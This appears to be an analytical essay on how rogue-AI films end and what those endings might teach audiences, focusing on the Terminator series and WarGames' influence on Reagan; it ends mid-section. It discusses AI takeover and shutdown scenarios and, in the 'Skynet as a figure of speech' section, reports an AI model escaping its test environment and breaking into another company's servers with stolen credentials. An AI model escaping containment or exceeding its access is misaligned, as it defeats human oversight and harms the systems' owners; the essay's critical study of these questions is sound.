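# How films about AI catastrophe end, and what their endings teach audiences about whether AI can be defeated

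## How rogue-AI films end, and why the endings might matter

A rogue-AI film is one in which an artificial intelligence acts against its builders or against humanity. The plot predates most AI technology, appearing in *The Invisible Boy* (1957), where a supercomputer becomes sentient and its inventor announces that he is watching "the revolt of the machine". Film scholar Paula Murphy quotes the line in *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, an essay for the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* series that began in 1984, then made the idea familiar to people with no interest in science fiction. AI characters of all kinds now appear in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films, according to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, which used a model trained to sort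 more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries. About half of those characters are villains, a share that has held steady for seventy years.

Critics and researchers have mostly looked at how films about rogue AI portray the machine, but the endings show whether people can do anything about it once it has gone wrong. If somebody shuts the machine down in film after film, viewers might come to expect that a rogue AI can be shut down.

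Only evidence about viewers can settle whether these endings teach audiences that AI can be defeated. Watching a film shows what happens in it, and interviewing its makers can show what they intended, but neither shows what audiences came to believe. Writers on the subject often move from one of these to the next without noticing. Verdict, a business and technology news site, discussed two films in which people defeat a malicious AI: *Atlas*, where the heroine outthinks it, and *T.I.M.*, where a spoken safe phrase stops a household robot. It described the endings as a clear message from the directors and writers that people can overcome great evil, and as a possible comfort to the wider population. Verdict is right about what happens in the films, but supporting its claim about the message would take interviews with the filmmakers, and supporting its claim about comfort would take surveys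 of viewers.

### Four kinds of ending

In a victory ending, people destroy or disable the machine, and the film presents the danger as over. In a containment ending, people capture the machine or lock it away, but it still exists. In a machine-wins ending, the machine achieves its goal and people cannot reverse it. In an unresolved ending, the danger or its cause remains when the film ends, and the film shows the audience that it does.

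That last condition matters because in most victory endings the causes survive too, though the film stops showing them. The causes are whatever allowed someone to build a dangerous machine and would allow someone to build another: the know-how, the computers, rivalry between builders, and the lack of a way to make the machine safe. Suppose a company builds a machine that attacks its staff, and an engineer drives a truck through it. The plans are still on the company's servers, and the data center across town still has the computers. A competitor that was six months behind now has less competition and still wants a machine of its own.

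In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a similar case involving a different technology. He imagined that one leading laboratory had built an assembler, a machine that can make many kinds of object with atomic precision, and that most of the research behind it was already in the open literature. Other laboratories would soon have assemblers too, and eventually somebody would use one to release a self-replicating robot that destroys the biosphere. Dealing with the first laboratory would therefore achieve very little. The only remedy in this scenario is to stop the technology from spreading until a defense exists, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could do this reliably for a technology with large commercial potential.

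The fourteen films below were chosen to show each kind of ending, so the proportions among them don't indicate how common each ending is in rogue-AI films.

| Film | Kind of ending | What happens, and what remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Victory | The surviving astronaut disconnects HAL. Mission control on Earth has a twin of the same computer. |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Machine wins | Two defense computers join up and rule the world. |
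| *The Terminator* (1984) | Unresolved | The heroine crushes the cyborg. The war it came from still lies ahead. |
| *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) | Unresolved | People and machines agree to a truce. The machines keep their city and the simulation. |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Victory | A detective destroys the central computer, VIKI. Its robots go into storage. |
| *Eagle Eye* (2008) | Victory | An investigator wrecks the Pentagon's surveillance computer. The defense secretary advises against building another. |
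| *Transcendence* (2014) | Victory | A virus shuts down an uploaded mind, and the world's networks and power with it. |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Machine wins | The android Ava kills her maker, locks in the programmer who helped her, and leaves. |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Victory | The heroes destroy every body Ultron has. Tony Stark, who helped make it, goes free. |
| *Upgrade* (2018) | Machine wins | An implanted chip takes over its host's body for good. |
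| *M3GAN* (2022) | Unresolved | A girl and her aunt destroy the killer doll. In the last shot a household device wakes up by itself. |
| *Atlas* (2024) | Victory | The heroine kills the rebel AI Harlan. Daily life still runs on AI. |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Containment | Agents trap the AI called the Entity in a storage device. |
| *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) | Unresolved | A man from the future has still not stopped the AI he came back to prevent. |

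Several of these classifications are arguable. *Transcendence* ends by hinting that a little of the machine survives in a garden. *WarGames* (1983) is missing because it doesn't fit cleanly into any of the four categories, since the computer abandons its attack by itself and nobody disables it. A sequel can also undo an ending. Murphy calls it an "unfinal death" when an AI that people seemed to have killed comes back, and one of her examples is HAL, who is restored in *2010: The Year We Make Contact*.

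*Transcendence* is the only victory in the table in which the heroes remove an underlying condition for rogue AI. They disable the computers, but this also cuts off electricity and communications worldwide. In *Eagle Eye*, an official raises the question of the next machine, but the speech doesn't commit anyone to act. The other victory endings don't address the question.

Murphy sees something similar in *Atlas*. The plot is about destroying a single arrogant AI, but the heroine relies on other AIs for news, coffee and finally her best chance of survival. Murphy suggests that these everyday entanglements with AI may be the greater threat, because they are much harder to capture or destroy than one villain.

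### Has anyone counted?

The only published count of endings seems to be a non-academic one, Jason Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, which sorted 157 films by outcome for a science-fiction website. People averted the threat in 81 films. Another 20 ended in "full doom", meaning that the machine won irreversibly. The other 56 had an AI in them but no human-ending catastrophe to avert. Of the 101 films with a serious threat, people averted it in 80 percent.

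Boyd's figures need careful handling. The article gives the dataset as 157 films in one place and 61 in another, and it puts full doom at roughly one film in nine, though 20 out of 157 is closer to one in eight. More seriously, Boyd defines a category for films that end with the threat still active but leaves it out of his results table. Any unresolved endings in that table must therefore be counted in another category, most likely "threat averted". His commentary suggests this too, since he says that the first *Terminator* film averts the threat, "sort of", and illustrates "threat averted" with a killer doll getting what she deserves. The table above lists both *The Terminator* and *M3GAN* as unresolved.

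Of the 101 films with a serious threat, 81 are classified as averting it, and 31 of those would have to be reclassified to bring victories below half. That is a lot of films, though perhaps not an impossible number in a genre that often ends by hinting that the machine has survived. It seems safe to say that the machine seldom wins outright. It is plausible but unproven that most rogue-AI films end in a clean victory.

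The academic work does not fill the gap. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) coded 108 distinct robots from 134 films for appearance, role, intelligence, loyalty and general behavior, but they did not record how the plots ended. The closest they came was dividing service robots into "servants", which stay in service until the end of the story, and "freedmen", which leave it. They also found that 49 of 59 robots in servant or assistant roles were loyal to their owners. Anyone who wanted the endings would have to watch the films again, because the dataset counts robots rather than films, and a franchise with the same robot in it counts once, under its first film.

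Chris Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018), a long series of posts by a designer who studies the technology in science fiction, comes closer to the question but doesn't answer it. Noessel listed well over a hundred films and television shows and asked what an audience might reasonably conclude from each about AI in the real world. His ranking of these "takeaways" by critics' ratings has 34 entries, including "AI will seek to subjugate us" and "AI will deceive us", but none is that people will win. Noessel also scored each title's tone and found screen stories slightly more negative than positive about AI overall. But tone is a poor guide to outcome. *Atlas* portrays its villain with deep suspicion and ends happily, while *Upgrade* is a lively action film in which the machine gets everything it wanted.

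A German study of films from the 1970s to the 2010s has a similar gap, at least in the published summary. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, reports that Nadine Hammele's book on AI in Western cinema found 15 films in which an AI endangers all of society and 14 in which it endangers individuals. The summary gives the outcome of the love stories and parent-child stories (the relationships fail after a while), but not of the threats.

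In his survey, Noessel sorts fictional AIs by ability. His top category is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He doubts that one has ever been properly shown on screen, "because characters keep outthinking it". An AI that human characters can outwit is not a superintelligence, even if the script calls it one. On this view, audiences can learn very little from a victory ending about whether people could beat a superintelligence, because the writers had to make the AI less intelligent so that people could win.

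### The standard disaster plot

AI films inherited endings in which humans win from older monster and invasion films. *The Imagination of Disaster*, a 1965 essay by the critic Susan Sontag, describes the usual plot of such films from the previous fifteen years in five stages. First, the thing arrives, and typically one person sees it, often a young scientist. Second, it destroys something in front of many witnesses, confirming the hero's report. Third, scientists and generals confer in the capital, governments declare an emergency, and old enemies cooperate. Fourth, there are further atrocities, the counterattacks fail, and the hero's girlfriend is in danger. Fifth, after more conferences that assume the thing must be vulnerable to something, the hero works out its weakness in a laboratory, and the military mounts an untested weapon, which works. The couple embrace and look up at the sky,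 wondering whether they have seen the last of the invaders.

The films in the table often follow this pattern, with the search for the one thing that can hurt the monster becoming a search for a virus, a kill code or a central server. Boyd observes that because a good story needs a climax, the screenwriters of AI films supply something physical to destroy, which encourages a fantasy that "the system can still be located". His full-doom films tend to be ones where the AI runs the missiles or the city, or is the world its victims live in, and there is no single server to blow up.

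Sontag thought these films distracted people from real terrors, above all nuclear war, by showing them exotic dangers with last-minute happy endings, and also made those terrors feel normal by rehearsing them so often. She complained that the films contained no social criticism. They showed science as an adventure or a technical answer to a danger, and hardly ever as an activity tied up with political interests, so whatever was wrong with society was blamed on the invader.

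That is close to a complaint about underlying conditions, and it predates *2001*. But it fits some AI films badly. In an invasion film, the invader comes from outer space, and once it is dead the threat may really be gone. In a rogue-AI film, somebody built the machine, and the better films spend time on who and why. *Colossus* is about two governments that each wanted a computer in charge of their missiles. These films therefore contain the material for the criticism Sontag found missing, but a victory ending lets the audience forget it in the last ten minutes. Sontag was interpreting films and had no data on how they affected viewers.

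### Good-story bias

Late in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom asked what might be distorting people's estimates of humanity's prospects, and one possibility he raised was fiction. Much of what people hear about the far future comes from entertainment, and writers and studios pick futures that make good stories. If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are plausible, those futures will become familiar and seem more likely than they are. A future that makes a bad story will seem far-fetched merely because nobody has filmed it. Bostrom's example was humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning or any successor. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, though it would be less fun to watch.

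Bostrom called the resulting error good-story bias. To correct for it, he suggests raising our confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. Applied to existential risks, his term for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its potential, this correction shifts probability toward the disasters that would make the dullest stories. It may also raise the total probability of such a disaster. Bostrom says only that this is possible, but it could happen because the dramatic futures that lose probability include all those in which somebody saves the world.

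His own example of an AI disaster, elsewhere in the same paper, would make a bad film. People build a superintelligence and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the whole solar system into a computer to get the answer, killing the person who asked. The story has no villain, and it has no fight because the scenario assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to do this.

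The argument's weak point is that Bostrom supposed, without showing, that films shape people's sense of what is plausible, though surveys and experiments on audiences could test this. He called the data on related questions about how people judge risk ambiguous. Most people think they are less likely than others to fall victim to common risks, and about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver. Yet the public is also said to overestimate well-publicized dangers such as plane crashes, and one study he cited suggested that people estimate risks about as rationally as their information allows. He also warned against applying findings about personal risks to the end of humanity. Even if every step of the argument is right, it indicates only which way to adjust an estimate, not by how much.

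Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brought up advanced AI, people very often answered with the title of a film. He objected that films are not evidence. Nuclear accidents carry information about how the world works because they actually happened, whereas a screenwriter invented Skynet and made events turn out as the plot required. A storyteller also has to commit to one course of events, while an honest forecaster would spread the probability over many. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to be right as a forecast.

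Yudkowsky thought the damage extended even to people who know that a film is made up, because they start from the film and adjust. They say that AI will not be like *The Terminator* and then discuss how it will differ, so a film from 1984 still determines which possibilities get any attention.

This rule also applies to films in which people lose, which its users sometimes forget. *Colossus* is no more evidence that people would lose than a victory ending is that they would win, so a critic who calls it the realistic film needs an argument from outside the cinema. People can still learn from fiction, because a film can introduce them to a possibility they had never thought of, but it isn't evidence of how likely that possibility is.

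### The complaint that the films exaggerate

Many AI researchers worry instead that films misrepresent AI, and some object to news outlets that illustrate small technical advances with film stills of metal skeletons. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has said that films like *The Terminator* do not match how people build AI systems now or will build them in the foreseeable future. He is also among the most prominent scientists warning of catastrophic risk from AI. Stephen Hawking took the danger seriously as well, but he objected to the motive that films give the machines. He said the real risk "isn't malice but competence", because a very capable machine whose goals differ from ours would harm us the way a dam builder floods an anthill in the valley.

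*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of robot behavior that draws its test cases from science fiction, argues both that the films make AI look too dangerous and that they make it look dangerous in the wrong way. The study used a language model to tag the reasons for bad decisions by fictional AIs and robots, across 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason, at 14.8 percent, was that the machine misinterpreted its instructions. The study also found that real language models' choices agreed well with human judgment and poorly with the fictional machines' choices, and concluded that the plot device of misinterpreted instructions does not describe modern AI. It also argued that general intelligence brings common sense with it, which would make a disaster through absurdly literal obedience unlikely.

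The first conclusion looks sound, but the evidence is too weak to support the second. The second is meant to challenge the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But that thesis is about what a machine pursues, and a model that picks the humane option in a test has shown that it can identify which option people prefer. A machine could do this very well while working toward something else, just as Hawking's dam builder floods the anthill without misunderstanding the ants.

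Noessel's verdict on *The Terminator* is mixed. For his survey, he compared each title's takeaways with the recommendations of AI researchers and institutes. He gave a point for every match, subtracted five for every pointless myth, and multiplied the result by the film's rating from critics. *The Terminator* made his top ten. He credited it with showing how much safer people would have been if they had been able to shut Skynet off or had made human welfare a fixed part of its goals. But elsewhere in the same series, he blames the *Terminator* films for perpetuating the idea of an AI that is simply born evil.

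These films can both exaggerate the danger and understate it, because the two charges concern different quantities. One is how likely an AI is to turn on people, and the other is how likely people are to recover if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance of a serious attack by an AI and an even chance of surviving one, which makes a 5 percent chance of lasting catastrophe. Years of films then raise the first number to 30 percent and the viewer's confidence in a rescue to 90 percent. The viewer now thinks an attack is three times as likely, but puts the chance of lasting catastrophe at only 3 percent. Good-story bias would push both numbers up, since a robot war and a last-minute rescue each make a good story.

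*Avengers: Age of Ultron* arguably does both. Ultron, built to keep the peace, wakes up, reads about humanity and decides within minutes to destroy it, then makes speeches and jokes about it. A researcher who shares Bengio's or Hawking's complaint would object to much of that. But Ultron can also copy himself through the internet into any number of bodies, and the Avengers couldn't stop that by fighting. So the screenwriter has another android, the Vision, lock him out of the network shortly before the final battle. From then on Ultron exists only in the robots on the screen, and the Avengers can win by destroying every one of them.

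## The Terminator films: a victory that each sequel takes back

Time travel lets the heroes of the *Terminator* films attack Skynet before anyone has built it, so they have to work out what to destroy to end the danger. Most rogue-AI films never address that question. The heroes' answer changes from film to film, and each sequel begins by revealing something they missed.

### What the heroes destroy

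James Cameron directed *The Terminator* (1984) and wrote it with its producer, Gale Anne Hurd. Its heroine, Sarah Connor, has the smallest task in the series. Skynet, a computer network that Cyberdyne Systems built for the American nuclear command, became self-aware, judged all humans a threat and started a nuclear war. By 2029 the human resistance has beaten Skynet, which as a last resort sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she can have John, the son who will lead the resistance. Sarah crushes the cyborg in a hydraulic press. This saves John and the human victory decades later, but it doesn't stop Cyberdyne from building Skynet or prevent the war that will kill most of the human race.

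The press also leaves pieces behind. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Cyberdyne has the cyborg's damaged chip and one of its arms, and an engineer named Miles Dyson is copying them to design the processor that will make Skynet possible. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 2* entry calls this a causal loop, in which technology from the future leads to its own invention. The loop helps the heroes, because if Skynet's design has only one source, they can remove it. Dyson says his team would never have had these ideas without the chip. So he, Sarah, John and a reprogrammed Terminator blow up his laboratory, and Dyson dies in the raid. John throws the old chip and arm into a vat of molten steel. The Terminator then asks Sarah to lower it in too, because someone could copy its chip.

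Real technologies rarely have a single source. Outside the film, other laboratories would have been close behind Dyson's, as in Bostrom's example of the assembler. *Terminator 2* avoids this problem with a plot device, so the raid's success is not evidence of whether raiding a real laboratory would work.

Even within the story, the heroes leave many of the causes of Skynet in place. The Terminator has told Sarah how Skynet comes to power. Cyberdyne becomes the military's largest computer supplier, bombers start flying without crews, Congress passes a Skynet funding bill, and the system goes online with human decisions removed from strategic defense. When Skynet becomes self-aware, people panic and try to shut it down, and it attacks. The heroes have removed the chip, but presumably the Air Force still wants uncrewed bombers and Congress would still pay for them.

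In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), made without Cameron, a military software developer has acquired Cyberdyne's patents and is building Skynet as a program that makes strategic decisions and protects defense computers. John and his future wife, Kate Brewster, rush to blow up Skynet's core but find only an old fallout shelter. Skynet has no core because it is software running on computers all over the world, and it launches the missiles while they are in the shelter. Boyd complained that AI films always supply something physical to destroy, but in this one the heroes go looking for such a target and there is none. The ending is just barely unresolved, because the audience has heard that people eventually win the war.

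*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) continues directly from *Terminator 2* and disregards the films in between. The raid worked, and Skynet never comes to exist. But one of the Terminators it had already sent into the past kills John in 1998, and somebody later builds Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare, which turns on humanity as Skynet did. Legion sends a machine back to kill its future enemy, a young Mexican woman named Dani Ramos. Sarah's success didn't prevent this new threat because Legion's builders developed it without Cyberdyne's chip, as one would expect if the know-how and the military demand were still around.

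*Dark Fate* comes closer than any other film in the series to blaming underlying conditions, but the audience learns almost nothing about who builds Legion or whether anyone could talk them out of it. Sarah and Dani destroy the machine that is hunting Dani and drive away to prepare for a war, much as Sarah did at the end of the 1984 film.

### Terminator 2's two endings

Cameron filmed a different last scene for *Terminator 2* that would have settled the question. It is set in Washington in 2029, the year of the war that the raid prevented. Sarah, played by Linda Hamilton in old-age makeup, sits in the playground she used to see burning in her nightmares. John, now a United States senator, pushes his daughter on a swing, and the girl later runs over to Sarah, who ties her shoe. In voice-over, Sarah recalls that August 29, 1997, the date of Skynet's attack, passed like any other day. Looper's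 *The Deleted Terminator 2* notes that only she and John know what humanity escaped.

The released ending shows no people. The camera moves along a dark highway while Sarah says she faces the unknown future with hope for the first time, because if a Terminator can learn the value of human life, maybe people can too.

The fullest account of the change comes from Cameron's co-writer, William Wisher, in an interview that Cranswick published in 2017 as *Exclusive Interview*. A preview audience saw the playground scene and "didn't much care for it". Cameron then phoned Wisher and suggested a narration over spare footage shot for the drive to Cyberdyne. They passed a draft back and forth and finished it in about a night, cutting the words to fit the shot. Wisher came to prefer the new ending. He thought the first was "almost a little too happy" and the second was "more open and more cautionary",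 since people had won this round but had to stay vigilant.

Cameron gave a similar reason, which Cox quotes in a 1997 essay, *Terminator 2*. He hadn't wanted to wrap the story up neatly, and he saw the struggle as ongoing and perhaps endless. WhatCulture's *15 Things That Almost Ruined The Terminator Franchise* gives a third account, in which Cameron wanted to keep the playground ending, the executive producer, Mario Kassar, opposed it, and Cameron gave in after poor reactions at test screenings. WhatCulture gives no source for the quarrel, which Wisher's account doesn't mention. Cameron probably made the final decision, because Van Ling, who worked on the film and later produced its extended edition, told Coate (2016), in *Back from the Future*, that the director had full approval of the theatrical cut.

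So the preview prompted the change, and Cameron and Wisher decided what would replace the scene. The reasons they later gave explain why they liked the new ending, but it's hard to know whether they would have dropped the old one if the audience had enjoyed it.

It is also unclear what the audience disliked, because none of these accounts includes scores or viewers' comments on the playground. Arnold Schwarzenegger said in The Ringer's 2021 oral history of the production that people at the test screening named the ending as their favorite scene, but he meant the Terminator's farewell in the steel mill. Cameron told Syd Field in the interview *James Cameron Terminator 2* that he had set out to make people cry for a machine. Viewers who had just cried at the farewell may have found a sunny playground an anticlimax, or the makeup may have distracted them. The preview is evidence against the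 idea that audiences always want the happiest ending available, but it doesn't show that they wanted the danger to continue.

### What each ending leaves in place

The playground scene would have made *Terminator 2* a clear victory. In it, thirty-two years have passed since the attack was due, and nobody has built another Skynet. Audiences would have learned that a single raid on a laboratory was enough to stop Skynet for good.

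Yet the scene also contains the film's only hint of a remedy other than destruction. Sarah says that John now fights his war in the Senate, with common sense and hope as his weapons. Congress funded Skynet in the future they prevented, so a senator is well placed to stop a similar system. But Sarah doesn't mention a law, a treaty or a vote, and by 2029 there is apparently no threatening machine left.

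The highway ending falls between a victory and an unresolved ending. Skynet's parts are gone, and Sarah doesn't warn of another builder. The caution Wisher had in mind comes from the darkness and the word "unknown", while the narration is about hope. The ending leaves uncertain whether people can learn to value life, which for Cameron was the subject of the film. In the week of its release he told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Terminator's' Generator*, that it was about "the dehumanization we do on a daily basis". Thirty years later he told The Ringer that the story "isn't about machines" so much as our tendency to become like them. If the film leaves a cause in place, it is human violence. The ending doesn't address the know-how and the rivalry between builders, which matter more to whether someone would build another Skynet.

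Schwarzenegger took a more cheerful message from the same film. In The Ringer he summed up its philosophy as "no fate but what we make for ourselves" and said that people can have a future without those machines if they fight for it. He emphasized the promise in the story as a whole, whereas Wisher emphasized the warning in its last scene. Viewers may have split in the same way, but nobody seems to have asked them at the time.

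The playground ending survived on home video. According to user-written notes on the film database IMDb, one DVD hid a 156-minute version that included it. Viewers unlocked this version by entering 82997, the date of the attack, on the remote control. The words "The Future Is Not Set" then appeared on the menu, although the playground ending does settle the future.

### Did money bring Skynet back?

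The danger may return in each sequel for a simpler reason than anyone's views about technology. A studio can't easily sell a sequel to a story that has ended, so the writers have to reopen it.

Much of the series' history fits this. Cameron told The Ringer that he had more or less forgotten about *The Terminator* when Carolco Pictures offered him $6 million for another. Kassar, who ran Carolco, had by his own account already spent $15 million on the rights and had nothing to show for it. Ling told Coate that the story needed no film after the second, "other than financial considerations". The /Film article *Why James Cameron Came Back To The Terminator Franchise* says *Terminator 2* was designed to be sequel-proof, but by 1995 Cameron was telling *Variety* that he was ready to direct a third. The article also says that each sequel made without him was planned as the first part of a trilogy,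 and that poor results ended those plans. In one of them, *Terminator Genisys* (2015), the heroes stop Skynet from going online, but a scene during the credits shows that its core has survived, setting up a sequel that was never made.

Money is a less convincing explanation for the highway ending. /Film's *The Terminator 2 Alternate Ending That Would've Killed The Franchise* argues that the playground ending would have prevented sequels, and WhatCulture suggests that Kassar was glad to be rid of it. But Wisher and Cameron gave other reasons, and the playground ending wouldn't have ruled out sequels. *Dark Fate* begins in nearly the same world, where the date of the attack passed quietly, and restarts the war with one murder and one new AI.

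Commercial pressure can also push toward a closed ending. In /Film's *How Producer Gale Anne Hurd Saved 'The Terminator' From a Happy Ending*, Hurd recalled that development executives wanted the 1984 film to end with Sarah hugging Kyle Reese, the soldier who protects her, before the cyborg's metal skeleton rises from the fire. John Daly, whose company owned part of the rights, also tried to change the ending, and he and Cameron nearly came to blows. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says of *Terminator 2* that "Commercial considerations demand an upbeat ending". If the desire for profit can explain happy and open endings equally well, it doesn't do much to explain why a film got one and not the other.

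A deleted scene from the 1984 film suggests that the idea of the machine's remains leading to the next machine came six years before Carolco made its offer. In the scene, which Cameron shot for the end of the film, factory workers find the cyborg's chip, and the factory turns out to belong to Cyberdyne. CinemaBlend's *Terminator Writer Gale Anne Hurd Explains Why A Crucial Ending Scene Was Deleted* reports that he and Hurd cut it for technical reasons.

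The profit motive explains why the danger returns better than it explains how. For *Dark Fate*, the writers could have used another copy of Skynet, but they chose Legion, a new AI from an unrelated builder, which makes a different point about where the danger comes from. Cameron, who produced the film and helped write its story, had told *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that combining strong AI with robotic weapons would be "the next big arms race", and that it was only a question of who got there first. Legion fits that view, but he and his co-writers may have invented it simply because they needed a villain after erasing Skynet.

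None of this settles what viewers learned, because they could still learn from a sequel made purely for money that destroying one machine isn't enough. But they would have had to watch the later *Terminator* films to learn it. *Terminator 2*, in which the raid succeeds, earned about $520 million worldwide. Twenty-eight years later, *Dark Fate* showed someone building a hostile AI anyway. It earned $261 million on a budget of $185 million and lost money.

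### Skynet as a figure of speech

Audiences have not always taken the side that the filmmakers expected. Paul Brians, a scholar of nuclear-war fiction, saw the first film with a young crowd that "gleefully rooted for the Terminator", a machine sent to bring about human extinction. Brians (2016) adds in *Nuclear Holocausts* that a *Village Voice* critic reported whoops and applause at the cyborg's entrance. Cameron told the *Los Angeles Times* that it bothered him when people began to think of the Terminator as a good guy, and that he made the sequel's machine a protector partly in response.

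In public discussion of AI, people now use the films mainly as a source of names for things going wrong. On July 22, 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr (2026) report in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press story, that the date became "Skynet Day". They also recall that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem that machines might be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. When reports appeared about Lavender, a system that ranks people for the Israeli military by how likely they are to be militants, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name.

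Officials even use the films to reassure people. *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin's chapter in a 2026 textbook on AI in the media, cites a US Government Accountability Office post titled "Still a Long Way from Judgment Day". The chapter also quotes the researchers Watts and Bode, who call *Terminator* references "ubiquitous" in the study of autonomous weapons. Yisong Yue, a Caltech computer scientist also quoted there, shares Bengio's complaint and finds the films' details of how AI might kill us "completely ludicrous".

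Curtin argues that *Terminator 2* has made people more afraid of AI and made it harder for experts to give a grounded account of it. The claim about experts is plausible, given how often they end up talking about the films. The claim about fear rests partly on an opinion poll that found Americans curious, worried and divided about AI, but such a poll can't show that a 1991 film caused those attitudes.

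In all these examples, people refer to the catastrophe and leave out the rescue. Nobody who called July 22 "Cyberdyne Day" meant that someone would prevent the disaster. This is only a small reason to doubt that the series has taught people to expect a victory over AI, because someone can joke about Skynet and still assume that engineers will solve the problem.

### What Cameron says about real AI

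Cameron's recent warnings are about weapons and stay close to the premise of his first Terminator film. In an August 2025 *Rolling Stone* interview, which GamesRadar+ covered in *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, he said there was still a danger of "a Terminator-style apocalypse" if people joined AI to weapons systems, including nuclear defense. He argued that battles now move so fast that only a superintelligence could process the information in time. He hoped people would be smart enough to keep a human involved, but noted that human error had already brought the world close to nuclear war more than once.

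On this account, the danger begins when a government decides to connect a machine to its missiles for a reason that will seem good at the time: the other side is faster. Melting a chip would not prevent that decision. In *Terminator 2*, the Terminator expresses the same idea when he describes the funding bill and the uncrewed bombers, but his speech takes less than a minute, and then the heroes go to find Dyson. The press coverage simplified the idea again, with Kurko (2025) putting Skynet in the headline *James Cameron Warns Military AI Could Trigger a Real-Life Skynet*.

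The 2026 coverage relied largely on older remarks. For Skynet Day, Kellman and Bahr used a 2023 interview in which Cameron said that once AI becomes a weapon, "You have no ability to de-escalate", and a 2024 video in which he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". When *Terminator 2* returned to cinemas worldwide for its thirty-fifth anniversary, JoBlo's *James Cameron says ecstasy* article drew on the 2021 oral history.

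Newser's *James Cameron Warns of 'Terminator-Style Apocalypse'* reports that Cameron named climate change, nuclear weapons and superintelligence as three threats peaking at the same time, then wondered, rather ambiguously, whether superintelligence might be the answer to them. The heroes of his *Terminator 2* (1991) are in a somewhat similar position, since they need one Terminator to save them from another.

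## WarGames and Mission: Impossible: two films that reached the White House

A film's effect on a president is easier to trace than its effect on most viewers, because staff describe the president's reactions to reporters and archives keep the orders he signs. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983, the weekend it opened, and Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023. Each later signed an order about computers, and journalists gave the film some of the credit. *WarGames* ends with the danger over, while *Dead Reckoning* ends with a hostile AI still at large, so comparing the two cases is a rough way to judge whether the ending mattered.

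### How WarGames stops its machine

In *WarGames*, a surprise drill reveals that many American missile crews will not turn their launch keys. The military's engineers replace the crews with WOPR, a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. WOPR plays simulated wars all day and learns from them. David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, reaches it by mistake while using his modem to dial one number after another in search of a games company. He guesses the password of its designer, Stephen Falken, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR can't distinguish the game from a real war, and it keeps playing after David disconnects, filling NORAD's screens with Soviet missiles that don't exist.

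The officers at NORAD nearly fire back. Falken and David persuade them to wait until the first missiles are due to land, and the bases that should have been destroyed report that they are fine. But WOPR is still trying to win, and it starts working out the launch codes to fire the real missiles itself. Nobody can log in to stop it, and disconnecting it would launch the missiles. So Falken and David set it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them and gives up, remarking that "the only winning move is not to play".

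In most rogue-AI films somebody finds the machine's weak point, but in WarGames somebody teaches WOPR that nuclear war has no winner. This works only because WOPR is trying to win. A machine whose goal was to get people out of the way could have run the same simulations and found several outcomes that met its goal. WOPR gives back control of the missiles at the end, but as the officers cheer, nobody proposes sending the missile crews back or cuts the phone line.

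The writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, cared most about the crews. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker sums up the film's message on nuclear weapons as "don't get humans out of the loop". He recalls that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, loved it. Over a drink, Hartinger told the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to remove people to make the system faster, and that he slept well after some false alarms because he was in charge.

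### Reagan's question

Lasker arranged the Camp David screening by calling the First Lady's office shortly before the film opened. The Reagans had been dinner guests of his parents when he was a boy. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening on June 4, told MEL Magazine that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor, referring to the scene in which David gets a payphone to work with the ring from a soda can, said that it could and that he had done it.

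The rest of the story comes mainly from the journalist Fred Kaplan. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, that Reagan was meeting officials and members of Congress on June 8 about a new nuclear missile and arms talks when he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed, and fifteen months later Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, or NSDD-145, a confidential order on the security of government computers and communications.

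Kaplan (2016) also told the story in The New York Times, based on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential library. The White House's *Attendance at Meeting with the President* (1983) names sixteen members of Congress who came that morning, the same number Kaplan gives, though it can't confirm what anyone said.

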